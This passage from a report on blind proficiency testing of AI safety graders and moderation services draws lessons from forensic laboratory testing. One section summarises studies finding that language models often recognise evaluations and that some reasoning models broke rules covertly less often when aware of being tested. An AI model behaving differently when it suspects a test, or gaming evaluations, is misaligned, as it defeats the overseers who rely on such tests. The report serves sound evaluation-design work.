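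Older studies of drug testing found even larger gaps. In trials in 1973 and 1975, laboratories found a larger share of the drugs in open samples than in identical blind ones in every available comparison, according to Peterson and Gaensslen's review. A study of federal test data from 1978 to 1980 found blind scores 27 percentage points below those for mailed samples. Later studies mostly found much smaller differences. The table gives the share of wrong or unacceptable results in the blood lead study and in three studies from the review:

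| Test | Open | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Blood lead, published 2001 | 4.5% | 17.7% |
| Drugs in urine, 1987 (open) and 1989 (blind) | 0.8% | 3% |
| HIV, US Army laboratories, 1988 | 0% | 0.4% |
| HIV, 6,967 pairs of split specimens, 1996 | 0.16% | 0.23% |

Peterson and Gaensslen attribute the improvement to better technology and higher standards, but add that some studies may have been too small to detect a difference. The blood lead results show that the gap had not closed everywhere.

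The errors in the blind drug and HIV tests were mostly false negatives. One explanation in the review is that laboratories used a cheaper, less sensitive method when nobody specified which to use. This is probably the most useful finding for graders, because some services also have a cheap method and an expensive one. In a system like OpenAI's, where fast classifiers decide which texts a slower reasoning model sees, an operator could send every test item to the slower model. The test results would then not reflect the harmful texts that the fast classifiers normally let through.

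A gap between open and blind scores can come from differences in the test items as well as from special treatment. *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly, 1999) compared how well laboratories identified fungi in New York's open and covert tests. Error rates were similar for *Candida albicans*, a common yeast, but significantly higher in the covert tests for several other species. The open tests used ideal specimens grown in the best conditions, while the covert ones used fungi from patients, so easier samples may explain some of the difference. A scheme for graders would have the same problem if its open items were tidier than its blind ones, so it should divide one pool of items at random between the two tests.

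### Blind tests in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which does forensic work mainly for the city's police, started putting blind tests into its own casework in 2015. A quality division separate from the laboratory sections makes up the cases and knows the expected answers (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). The program is an internal check rather than a comparison between laboratories, and the centre still takes the open tests required for accreditation.

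Each case needs a believable history. The staff take a case number from the police records system, a name and date of birth from a fake-name website, and a street address from an online map. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the vendor's label and put the tubes in a standard police kit. For drug cases, they use real street drugs that the police were about to destroy, because analysts easily recognised the pure standards from vendors. Several police officers let the division submit requests in their names. The division tells the officer after submitting a request, so that the officer doesn't reveal the test by sounding puzzled if an analyst asks about the case.

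By the end of 2018 the centre had submitted 973 cases and completed 901. All the completed cases were satisfactory, and analysts identified 51 as tests. Excluding 40 firearms checks in which the examiners knew they were taking part, the detection rate was 5.9%. The rate varied a good deal by section, with analysts spotting 31 of 284 drug cases but only one of 107 fingerprint comparisons.

Small details gave the tests away. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers ended up in the same batch. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples had almost identical spectra. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and guessed correctly that it was a test, though she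 had never examined that gun.

The centre gives analysts a gift card for correctly identifying a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. They also have to explain what gave the test away, which helps the quality division improve the next case. Without the reward, analysts might keep quiet about tests they had noticed. Some may do so anyway, so 51 is the minimum number of tests they noticed.

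The record of no unsatisfactory results does not show that every answer was correct, because "satisfactory" also covers some inconclusive answers. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) analyses 51 blind cases that the firearms section completed between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners never matched bullets or cartridge cases from different guns, and never ruled out a true match. But they called 225 of 558 comparisons inconclusive, including 106 of the 143 comparisons of items from different guns. The centre accepts an inconclusive answer if the evidence does not support a firmer one, and it made many of these cases difficult on purpose. The results are good evidence that examiners rarely make a definite false claim, but weaker evidence of how often they reach the right answer. A grader can also avoid answering, by returning an error or a refusal, and an organiser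 who left those out would similarly make the grader look more accurate than it is.

Blind cases also tested parts of the work that an open test would miss. In one, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint processing, so the centre added a third check. In another, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a cocaine sample because the quality division, which ran the tests, had contaminated it. An organiser of grader tests should therefore recheck its own item before blaming the grader for a surprising verdict.

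### What could give a test away to a grader's operator

An operator can search its whole traffic automatically, while Houston's analysts noticed clues only in the cases they handled. On the other hand, text has no handwriting or smell. The main clues, with a remedy for each, are these:

| Clue | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The account belongs to the organiser, or is new and has no other use | Send items through the accounts of ordinary clients | Clients must agree and must keep test verdicts out of their own statistics |
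| Hundreds of items arrive in an hour, or on the same dates every year | Spread them over weeks and follow the client's normal daily pattern | The round takes longer, and the grader may change before it ends |
| The operator has seen the text before | Send each item to an operator only once, or write variants | New texts and variants need new labels |
| The items are short, tidy and written in one style | Base them on real messages, with their mistakes and surrounding text | Someone must remove personal details and check that the label still holds |
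| Half of the items are harmful | Mix them with harmless traffic in a normal proportion | More calls to the grader, though the filler needs no labels |

An unnaturally high share of harmful items is probably the easiest clue to overlook. Suppose that 1% of a normal client's texts are harmful and that the organiser wants to test sensitivity on 200 harmful items. The organiser would need to add 19,800 harmless texts to make the set look normal. Twenty accounts, each sending 20 texts a day, could submit the whole set in 50 days. That is a modest volume, but the organiser would have to open the accounts, give each a believable purpose and find harmless texts to suit it.

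Borrowing a client's account is simpler. A client that sends 10,000 texts a day, 100 of them harmful, could add five harmful test items a day and finish the round in 40 days. This would add 5% to the client's harmful texts, raising their share of its traffic only from 1% to about 1.05%. Houston has a similar target, with blind cases equal to about 5% of each section's normal monthly output. But the items would have to suit the client. A request for help with a chemical weapon would stand out in a recipe site's traffic, so a round covering many categories would need several kinds of client.

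A drawback of a slow round is that the operator could replace the model partway through, and the score would then combine the results of two graders. The organiser should record the date of every verdict, and could use statistical checks to identify which model is answering and decide whether to split the results.

The organiser could also test the disguise by asking the operator, after the round, to name the accounts or texts it believed were tests, with a reward for right guesses and a penalty for wrong ones, as in Houston. Good guesses would show that the disguise had failed, and if the operator gave its reasons, the organiser could use them to improve it. Poor guesses would be weaker evidence that the disguise had worked, since an operator that had been giving tests special treatment would have a strong reason to pretend it hadn't recognised them.

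### When the model recognises the test

A model might also recognise a test from the text of its items, even if nobody at the company intends it to. Sending the items through a borrowed account doesn't prevent this, because the text stays the same.

General-purpose models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to identify which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a simple human baseline. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently in one. However, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025)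 found that OpenAI's reasoning models were less likely to break rules secretly when they were aware of being tested, and gave evidence that the awareness itself caused part of the difference.

Neither study tested graders. Both examined the model's own behavior, whereas a grader judges someone else's text, so it is unclear how suspecting a test would change its verdicts. It might flag more text because test prompts are usually harmful, which would raise sensitivity and lower specificity. A prompted judge is the most likely to be affected, because it is the same kind of model as those in the studies. A small classifier's score could shift in much the same way without it recognizing the test, if it learned from its training data that text in the style of a well-known benchmark is usually harmful.

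The wording around a text can change a grader's verdict. Verdicts changed, for example, when Alloula and colleagues left safety out of their judges' instructions. But those judges were reacting to the subject of the task rather than to being tested.

An organiser could measure the operator's and the model's contributions separately with one pool of harmful items, divided at random into four groups:

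| | No sign of a test in the text | Signs of a test in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary client's account | Group A | Group B |
| Declared test account | Group C | Group D |

The signs might be an item number or a heading such as "evaluation set", added without changing the passage to be judged. If the grader catches more harmful items in group C than in group A, the operator is probably treating the test account differently. If it catches more in group B than in group A, the added text is affecting the verdict, though an operator's filter that searches for such headings could produce the same result. Dividing harmless items into the same groups would show whether the grader had become more accurate or was just flagging more of everything.

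With 200 harmful items in each group, the experiment could detect a large effect but not a small one. If the grader caught 95% of the items in one group and 85% in another, the margin of error on the 10-point difference would be about 6 points. A 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment would easily detect a gap as large as the 13 points in the blood lead study.

To hide the test from a model, the organiser mainly has to make the items realistic. It can easily leave out obvious headings, but a model may react to subtler signs, such as an unusually explicit request or a conversation with no irrelevant detail. The organiser could ask several strong models to pick out the test items from among real messages, then rewrite the items they find most easily. The grader's own model might still spot the test items, particularly if the operator has a stronger, unreleased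 model.

### Suspended accounts, contracts and stored items

Sending harmful text to a moderation service is normal use, but the operator of a general-purpose model may monitor traffic for misuse. A monitor could mistake a test item about nerve agents for the client's own request, even when the prompt asks for a verdict on it. If the operator suspends the account, the round stops halfway and the investigation may expose the test. If the account belongs to a real client, that client may also lose a service its business depends on, which is a greater risk than the Houston officers took when they lent their names.

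The organiser also has to read each operator's terms of service. A contract might forbid false details at registration, several accounts for one customer, attempts to probe the safety system, or access for a third party through a client's account. Terms vary, as do the laws that apply to a breach, so the organiser needs legal advice for each service and country. A method may be acceptable for one grader but not another, and the scheme would then be comparing blind results with open ones. The panel advising Peterson and Gaensslen was also uneasy about the ethics of having police officers deceive laboratories. Clients who lend their accounts to a scheme would be deceiving operators in a similar way.

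Even a successful blind test leaves copies of the items with the operator. If the operator trains on its traffic, a later version of the grader may have learned them. Items that the grader found difficult are especially likely to be used this way, because staff trying to improve it would want examples near the threshold. The organiser should prefer clients whose contracts exclude all their data from training. Such a contract protects the test items without identifying them, but only if the operator keeps its promise. Retiring items after use is safer but means paying for new ones.

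Forensic laboratories also have to keep test material out of places where it could do harm. Houston put staff members' fingerprints under false names in a local database only, and used cases that would not lead to a search of the state or federal databases. Its internal DNA database keeps the test profiles out of the national system. Peterson and Gaensslen's project had forms for laboratories and police agencies to certify that they had deleted the profiles created for a test. A grader scheme could ask an operator for a similar certificate, but only after revealing which items were tests, so this would make sense for items the organiser was about to retire anyway.

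### Secret tests or tests by agreement

Covert testing, without the operator's knowledge or consent, can include operators who would refuse to take part, and it gives operators no warning. But the organiser carries the legal risk, has no protection if an account is suspended, and may face a dispute over the validity of its published results.

Alternatively, the operator can agree to blind tests at undisclosed times. The agreement can permit the test traffic despite the normal terms, protect the accounts that carry it and exclude client data from training. It should not require the organiser to list the accounts or dates in advance. If the operator needs someone who can lift a mistaken suspension, that person should be outside the team that runs the grader and should learn of a test account only when a problem arises. Houston's quality division is similarly separate from the analysts, reporting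 directly to senior management.

Laboratories can be tested blind even when they have agreed in advance to take part. Peterson and Gaensslen sent made-up cases to ten of 39 DNA laboratories that had agreed to be possible targets. One laboratory recognised the test. Two cases were never completed, one because of a backlog and the other because of a misunderstanding between the project team and the police. Analysts in Houston also know that the blind testing programme exists and are offered a reward for spotting the tests, but they still missed most of them.

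Agreeing to blind tests might make an operator try harder all year, but this benefits clients if the operator cannot tell which texts are tests, because it then has to improve the service for all the traffic that might contain one. Parsons and colleagues suggest that even occasional blind tests may discourage laboratories from giving samples special care. Blind testing fails if the operator can narrow down which traffic might contain tests, for example because only three clients take part. A scheme therefore needs many more willing clients than it uses in any one round.

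Peterson and Gaensslen's advisory panel had several main objections to a national programme of blind tests for DNA laboratories, including cost, complicated logistics and possible problems with the national DNA database. The panel recommended postponing the programme until it was clear how well accreditation and outside audits of cases served the same purpose. Peterson and Gaensslen estimated that a blind test would cost seven to 50 times as much as an open one. Sending one a year to each of 150 laboratories would have cost between $220,000 and $1.51 million, or roughly $1,500 to $10,000 per test. Much of the work was making physical evidence and getting it to the laboratory through the police. Houston found supplies cheap for most sections but concluded that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Text costs almost nothing to copy or send, and a blind item needs the same expert labels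 as an open one, so the extra expense of testing graders blind would come mainly from recruiting clients, adapting items to their traffic and negotiating agreements.

An organiser could run a large open round, where every grader receives the same items, and send a smaller random share of the pool blind, without identifying it as a test. The open round would allow detailed comparisons between graders, and the blind share would show whether special treatment had inflated the open scores. With 200 harmful items in each part, this check would detect large inflation but not small.

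Peterson and Gaensslen's panel preferred a simpler method, in which outsiders would review randomly chosen finished cases and repeat the DNA test if necessary. For graders, a client could save a random sample of real texts with the verdicts they received, and the organiser could have people label them afterwards. The grader would have answered before anyone chose the text, so neither the operator nor the model could have recognised it as a test. The client would need permission to share its users' messages, and would have to sample flagged and passed texts separately, because a simple random sample would contain very few harmful ones. Each grader would also be judged on different texts. The organiser could send the saved texts to other graders for comparison, but for those graders they would be test items and would need the same disguise as any others.

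## Scoring graders and comparing them with one another

When a round closes, the scheme organiser must decide which graders pass, using each grader's verdicts and a reference answer for every item. The simple pass rule used for US laboratories relies on very few samples, so it would let many poor graders through.

### The weakness of five samples

For most tests, a US laboratory receives five samples a round and needs 80% to pass, so it can get one wrong. The eCFR defines its performance as "unsuccessful", which can lead to penalties, if it fails two rounds in a row or two out of three.

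Suppose that a grader gives the right verdict on 80% of texts. The chance that it gets all five items right is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and the chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.41. It therefore passes a round with probability 0.74, and over a year of three rounds it has only a 17% chance of failing two or more. The same calculation for other graders, assuming that errors on different items are independent, gives:

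| Share of right verdicts | Chance of passing a round | Chance of being "unsuccessful" after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 92% | 2% |
| 80% | 74% | 17% |
| 60% | 34% | 74% |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 19% | 91% |

Even a grader that decides by coin toss has a 9% chance of passing for the year. Among the more accurate graders in the table, the rule barely distinguishes one that is wrong on 1 text in 20 from one that is wrong on 2 in 20.

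An organiser can learn more from five samples about a glucose test than about a grader. Each glucose result is a number, so five of them can show that an analyser reads 6% high even if every result is within the tolerance. A grader's flag is only right or wrong. The same is true of results from laboratories that test for the presence of a bacterium, but those laboratories also run their own controls with every batch or every day.

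### How many items a round needs

Suppose the organiser wants to tell a grader that catches 95% of harmful items from one that catches 90%. By the usual convention, the test should report a difference that isn't there no more than 5% of the time, and should detect a real one 80% of the time. If the two graders' errors are unrelated, the number of harmful items needed is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430

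where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Smaller differences quickly become expensive. Telling 95% from 92.5% would take about 1,470 items.

Since all graders in an open round receive the same items, the organiser can tell two graders apart with fewer items by comparing them item by item and counting only the items that one caught and the other missed. About 310 items are enough if the weaker grader also misses half of the items that the better one misses, and about 155 if it misses all of them. The organiser cannot know this overlap in advance, so 430 is a sensible number to plan for.

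With 430 harmful items, the organiser could set the pass mark at 398, or about 92.5%. A grader with a true sensitivity of 95% would pass about 99% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass about 5% of the time. A grader whose true sensitivity is close to the pass mark would still pass or fail largely by luck, however many items the round included.

Testing each of OpenAI's 13 categories separately with 430 harmful items would take 5,590 items in every language. Spreading 430 items over all 13 categories would leave about 33 in each, and the margin of error in a category would be about 10 percentage points for a grader that catches 90% of the items. That is too wide for a strict pass mark in each category. But a grader that missed every item in one category and caught all the others would score about 92% overall, almost enough to pass. A loose minimum in every category,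 such as 23 out of 33, would fail this grader but would hardly ever fail one with 90% sensitivity throughout.

### Separate limits for the two kinds of error

The organiser also needs a limit for harmless items. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024, using four public datasets of hate speech. On Civil Comments, a set of 50,000 fairly long comments of which half are toxic, their error rates correspond to these figures:

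| Service | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 91.9% | 92.5% | 92.2% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw, part of Google) | 79.1% | 96.7% | 87.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.4% | 82.9% | 78.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.8% |
| Google Natural Language | 98.2% | 41.6% | 69.9% |

A scheme that ranked graders only by sensitivity would put Google Natural Language first, though it wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless comments. On a forum with 10,000 comments, 100 of them toxic, it would flag 98 of the toxic comments and about 5,780 of the harmless ones. Perspective would easily pass a scheme that required 80% overall accuracy, despite missing a fifth of the toxic comments.

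How strict each limit should be depends on how the client uses the grader. A client who sends every flagged text to a human reviewer can tolerate many false alarms, while one who deletes flagged texts automatically cannot. The organiser could set a modest minimum for both rates and publish the exact figures for clients with stricter needs.

Both rates can also change sharply with the material. ToxiGen, another of the four datasets, consists of machine-written texts that are often hateful without using slurs. On these, Perspective's sensitivity fell to 24.6%, while its specificity was 98.8%. Its scores still ranked hateful texts above harmless ones fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful texts, which is useful for an operator to know after a failed round. Google's service had the opposite fault on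 the dataset's texts about Jewish people, flagging 385 out of 400 when only 200 were toxic. An organiser should therefore check specificity on texts about particular groups as well as overall.

These results describe the services as they were in 2024, before OpenAI released the model discussed earlier. They also show why a scheme should publish its raw counts. Hartmann and colleagues report that OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless texts in ToxiGen and missed 33.2% of the hateful ones. On a balanced dataset, those error rates would give an accuracy of about 81%, but they report 70.3%, and a reader cannot tell which figure is wrong.

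### Correcting a benchmark for the grader's errors

A client who knows both rates can correct a benchmark score by reversing the earlier calculation of how a grader's errors distort it. As a formula, that calculation is:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

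If a grader with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% flags 240 of a model's 2,000 answers (12%), the corrected rate of harmful answers is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80 = 8.75%, or 175 answers. As a check, the grader would catch about 149 of these and wrongly flag about 91 of the other 1,825, for a total of 240.

The corrected figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way if the two rates come from a round with 430 harmful and 430 harmless items. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty in specificity, because most of the model's answers are harmless. With 2,000 harmless items, it would shrink to about 2 points. A scheme meant to help clients correct their benchmarks therefore needs more harmless items than harmful ones.

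The harmless items used to measure specificity should also resemble the texts the client wants graded. A round should include harmless texts that look harmful, but a grader will make more mistakes on these than on ordinary answers. If its specificity on the model's actual answers were 98% instead of 95%, the true rate in the example would be 12% instead of 8.75%. This is another reason for the organiser to report results on ordinary texts separately, so that clients with ordinary texts can use that specificity. A negative result is a sign that the grader's measured sensitivity and specificity do not fit the client's texts. For instance, if the grader flagged only 4% of a model's answers, the formula would give −1.25% with the 95% specificity.

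Some clients only need to know whether a model's harm rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives a test for this that allows for the grader's errors and for the uncertainty in measuring them. With a limit of 10% and the same grader, a model exactly at the limit would have 13% of its answers flagged. By the paper's formula, a client with 10,000 graded answers, and error rates estimated from 430 harmful and 430 harmless ones, should accept the model only if the grader flags fewer than about 11.3%. This keeps the risk of accepting a model that is over the limit to about 5%.

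Feng and colleagues also found that every practical method they tried performed worse than an ideal test in which the error rates are known exactly. This supports a shared scheme, since one large round could measure a grader's error rates more precisely than most clients could afford to do alone.

However, the argument depends on a grader having the same error rates on every model's answers. Suppose that model A gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts and model B to 12%, but B usually starts its harmful answers with a warning. The grader catches 95% of A's harmful answers and only 60% of B's, with a specificity of 95% for both. It therefore flags 14% of A's answers and 11.6% of B's. If the client corrects both figures using the scheme's average sensitivity of 85%, the estimated rates of harmful answers are 11.3% for A and 8.3% for B. B still wrongly appears safer than A, and the correction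 has widened the gap between them from 2.4 to 3 percentage points.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examines AI judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one comparison that used the same error rates for both models clearly favoured the wrong one. The formula that corrects for judge errors divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so the effect of any mismatch in error rates grows as that number shrinks. For one judge, the number was 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on the other's, and dividing by 0.09 makes an error about 11 times as large.

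In Fiedler's simulations, a method called PPI++ was more reliable. The client has people label a small sample of the model's own answers, then adjusts the result using the grader's verdicts on the full set. Suppose people find 9% of 200 sampled answers harmful, and the grader flags 13% of the sample but 12% of all 2,000 answers. In the simplest version, the client lowers the 9% by that one-point difference and gets 8%. The full method also calculates how much weight to give the adjustment. PPI++ requires new labels for every model, the expense that published error rates were meant to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to label some answers from each model and use the scheme's published rates only if the grader's error rates on those answers look similar.

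### Comparing a grader with the rest

Besides a pass or a fail, laboratories often receive a z-score, which shows how far their result is from the target compared with the normal spread of results:

z = (result − target) / standard deviation

If the target for a glucose sample is 100 milligrams per decilitre and the standard deviation is 4, a laboratory that reports 109 has a z-score of 2.25. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, a score between 2 and 3 or between −3 and −2 is a warning, and anything further from zero calls for action. If the results follow a normal distribution, about 5% of scores will fall outside ±2 by chance and about 0.3% outside ±3.

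A grader's sensitivity or specificity over a whole round can have a z-score, but a single verdict can't. Suppose that nine graders catch 94%, 93%, 92%, 91%, 91%, 90%, 89%, 88% and 55% of the harmful items. The last grader did far worse than the others, but its z-score is −2.6, which is only a warning, because its own result lowers the average to 87% and raises the standard deviation to 12.1 points.

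A robust average avoids this by giving extreme results little or no influence. The simplest is the median, here 91%. To estimate the spread, the organiser can take the median distance from that median, which is 2 points, and multiply it by 1.48 to make it comparable with a standard deviation. The bad grader's z-score is then about −12, and the grader that caught 88% has a z-score of about −1.

US regulations instead handle outliers by removing results more than three standard deviations from the original mean, then recalculating the mean. This works reasonably well with thousands of laboratories. But in a group of ten or fewer, no result can be more than three standard deviations from a mean that includes it, so the rule never removes anything. A grader scheme may well have fewer than ten participants, so a robust average suits it better.

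Even a robust z-score only measures how unusual a grader is. If a grader that caught 99% were added to the nine in the example, it would get a warning score for being better than the others. If all the graders were poor, an equally poor one would score close to zero. The pass mark should therefore be based on the reference answers, and operators should receive z-scores as additional information.

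For graders, the closest equivalent to a peer group of laboratories with similar instruments is a group of services built on the same base model, the general model that an operator has trained further or given instructions to. If three services use the same model and catch 91%, 90% and 78% of harmful items, the third operator should probably look for a fault in its own prompt or threshold. But if the base model can't recognise coded threats, all three services will miss them and still look normal beside one another. Operators do not always reveal which model they use, so the organiser might have to make disclosure a condition of joining a peer group.

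### Graders that make the same mistakes

Even graders without a common base model can share errors, which is one reason their consensus makes a poor reference answer. Recent studies have measured how much their errors overlap.

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) measured how closely different models' judgements match. The researchers inserted failures such as exposed passwords into 2,904 records of AI coding sessions, and sixteen models scored the records for severity on a scale from 1 to 10. Apollo Research calculated the difference between each model's score and the reference score for every session, then checked whether these differences were correlated between pairs of models. The correlation reached 0.78 within Anthropic's Claude family and was 0.76 between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Google's Gemini models showed no comparable pattern.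 The two strongest Claude models also agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the reference.

The reference scores also came from a group of models, so an error in them could look like an error shared by the models being tested. Apollo Research reviewed cases by hand and agreed with the reference in 99 out of 100. That makes large errors unlikely, but a consistent difference of a point or so is still possible.

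Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate how many independent judges would provide as much information as a group of judges whose errors are correlated. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, that number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). They tested ten judges, five small open-weight models with two kinds of prompt each, on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

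Stronger models shared more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 300 pairs from a safety dataset, and found an average correlation of 0.60 between their errors. At that correlation, the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

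The evidence is mixed on whether choosing graders from different companies helps. Apollo Research found that its best combinations always mixed model families, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports stronger correlations between models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). The Gemini family was also the exception in Apollo Research's results, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one made more difference: the average correlation was only 0.07. However, the small models were much less accurate, and on one of the two datasets the majority vote of the three leading models was still better than that of a mixed group of 11.

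Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a majority vote among many models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Graders that return only a yes or a no have one possible wrong answer for each text, so any two that are wrong about a text will agree.

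Some statistical methods estimate error rates from patterns of agreement, without reference answers. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), these methods typically assume that models' errors are independent given the right answer, and they fail when models share errors. An organiser could not use them to avoid paying for human labels.

A scheme with proper reference answers could publish how much any two graders' errors overlap, which clients cannot easily find out for themselves. Suppose that a client uses two graders that each miss 15% of harmful texts, and blocks a text if either flags it. If the errors are independent, 2.3% of harmful texts get past both graders. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the figure rises to 9.9%, although the client still pays for the second grader and accepts its false alarms.

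### What existing comparisons have found

Several other studies have given different graders the same texts. They show what an organiser would have to deal with, although they are not proficiency schemes because they have no regular rounds or pass marks.

The largest set of texts comes from *Model-Dependent Moderation* by Fasching and Lelkes (2025). They built over 1.3 million English sentences from templates such as "All [group] are [phrase]", covering 125 groups of people, and sent them to seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and four general-purpose models. The average score for the hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation between the systems was more than 0.2.

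Part of this disagreement comes from the graders' different scales. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's service flags a text at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so OpenAI's would flag a text it scored at 0.5, while Mistral's would pass a text with the same score. Perspective returns only a score. An organiser should compare final verdicts, and ask operators whose graders return only scores to declare a threshold before the round.

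Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists, while OpenAI's gave them an average of 0.02. Whether praise for such a group is hateful depends on the policy, so neither result is clearly an error. The general-purpose model Mistral Large often refused to score sentences that contained a slur. A scheme would need a rule for scoring such refusals.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI judges for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The judges assessed a model's answers to 300 English prompts about advice and automated decisions in areas such as finance, and to 56 about violence and similar topics. When asked whether an answer was safe, the judges agreed on 92% of comparisons for the violence group and 74% for the advice group. Corrected for chance, on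 the same scale as kappa, agreement was 0.60 for the violence group and −0.04 for the advice group.

The 74% agreement in the second result is weak evidence of consistency, because most judges called nearly every advice answer safe and would have agreed most of the time even without reading the answers. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, called most of them unsafe because it held that an AI should not give such advice. If five judges called everything safe and a sixth called 80% unsafe, they would agree on 73% of comparisons, and their agreement corrected for chance would be below zero. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from one judge with a stricter policy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their figures cannot show which judges were right.

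The international network of government AI safety institutes collected human labels in a joint exercise, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. One AI judge assessed two models' answers in ten languages, and people then labelled the same answers. The judge and the people disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages: 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, and between 6% and 9% in Farsi, French and Korean.

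The most common reason was that an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the sample needed. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human reviewer found that it enabled the test. Errors like this would undermine the corrected comparison between models A and B above.

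The percentages combine both kinds of error, so they do not give the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Most languages had few reviewers, so the differences between languages may partly reflect how strict those reviewers were. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports a later exercise on AI agents, used two judges instead of one. The human labellers could see the judges' assessments, which may have drawn their own labels closer to them. Labellers in a proficiency scheme should not see any grader's verdict before giving their own.

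### Consistent but wrong

Consistency is easy to measure because it needs no labels, but a grader that gives the same verdict every time can still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested both consistency and bias in 16 AI judges that chose the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability in the study, 0.992 out of 1, but also the strongest bias towards one position. When shown each pair in both orders, it chose the first answer at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, with a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points.

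Safety graders usually assess one text at a time, so this bias would not affect them. But a grader that passes any answer with a warning at the top would be just as consistent, and would miss the same harmful answers every time. Consistency should therefore not earn a grader points towards the pass mark.

Norman and colleagues also compared 21 judges on several benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on one and 20th on another. The judges' results on the first were so close that tiny differences changed their order, and the second tested whether answers were objectively correct rather than which ones people preferred. A ranking of graders from a single round would also be unreliable where scores are close. With 430 harmful items, a grader that catches 91% has a margin of error of almost 3 percentage points, so the organiser in the earlier example could not reliably rank most of the eight better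 graders. It should publish the margin of error with each score and leave out the ranks.

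## Detecting silent changes between rounds

A score from a round describes the grader as it was on the day of the test. With three rounds a year, as in US laboratory testing, the next score comes about four months later. Between rounds, the operator can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or move a threshold in a minute. If a client sends 10,000 texts a day, 100 of them harmful, and the grader's sensitivity drops from 90% to 75% the day after a round, it misses 15 more harmful texts a day, or about 1,800 before the next round.

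Testing rounds may miss a short-lived fault entirely. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company withdrew the update within four days, as Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) recount in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. With three one-day rounds a year, the chance that one falls within any particular four days is only about 3%.

Some changes are accidental, and an operator can't announce them until it notices them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. Nobody detected the bugs for weeks, though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

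### Daily controls in the laboratory

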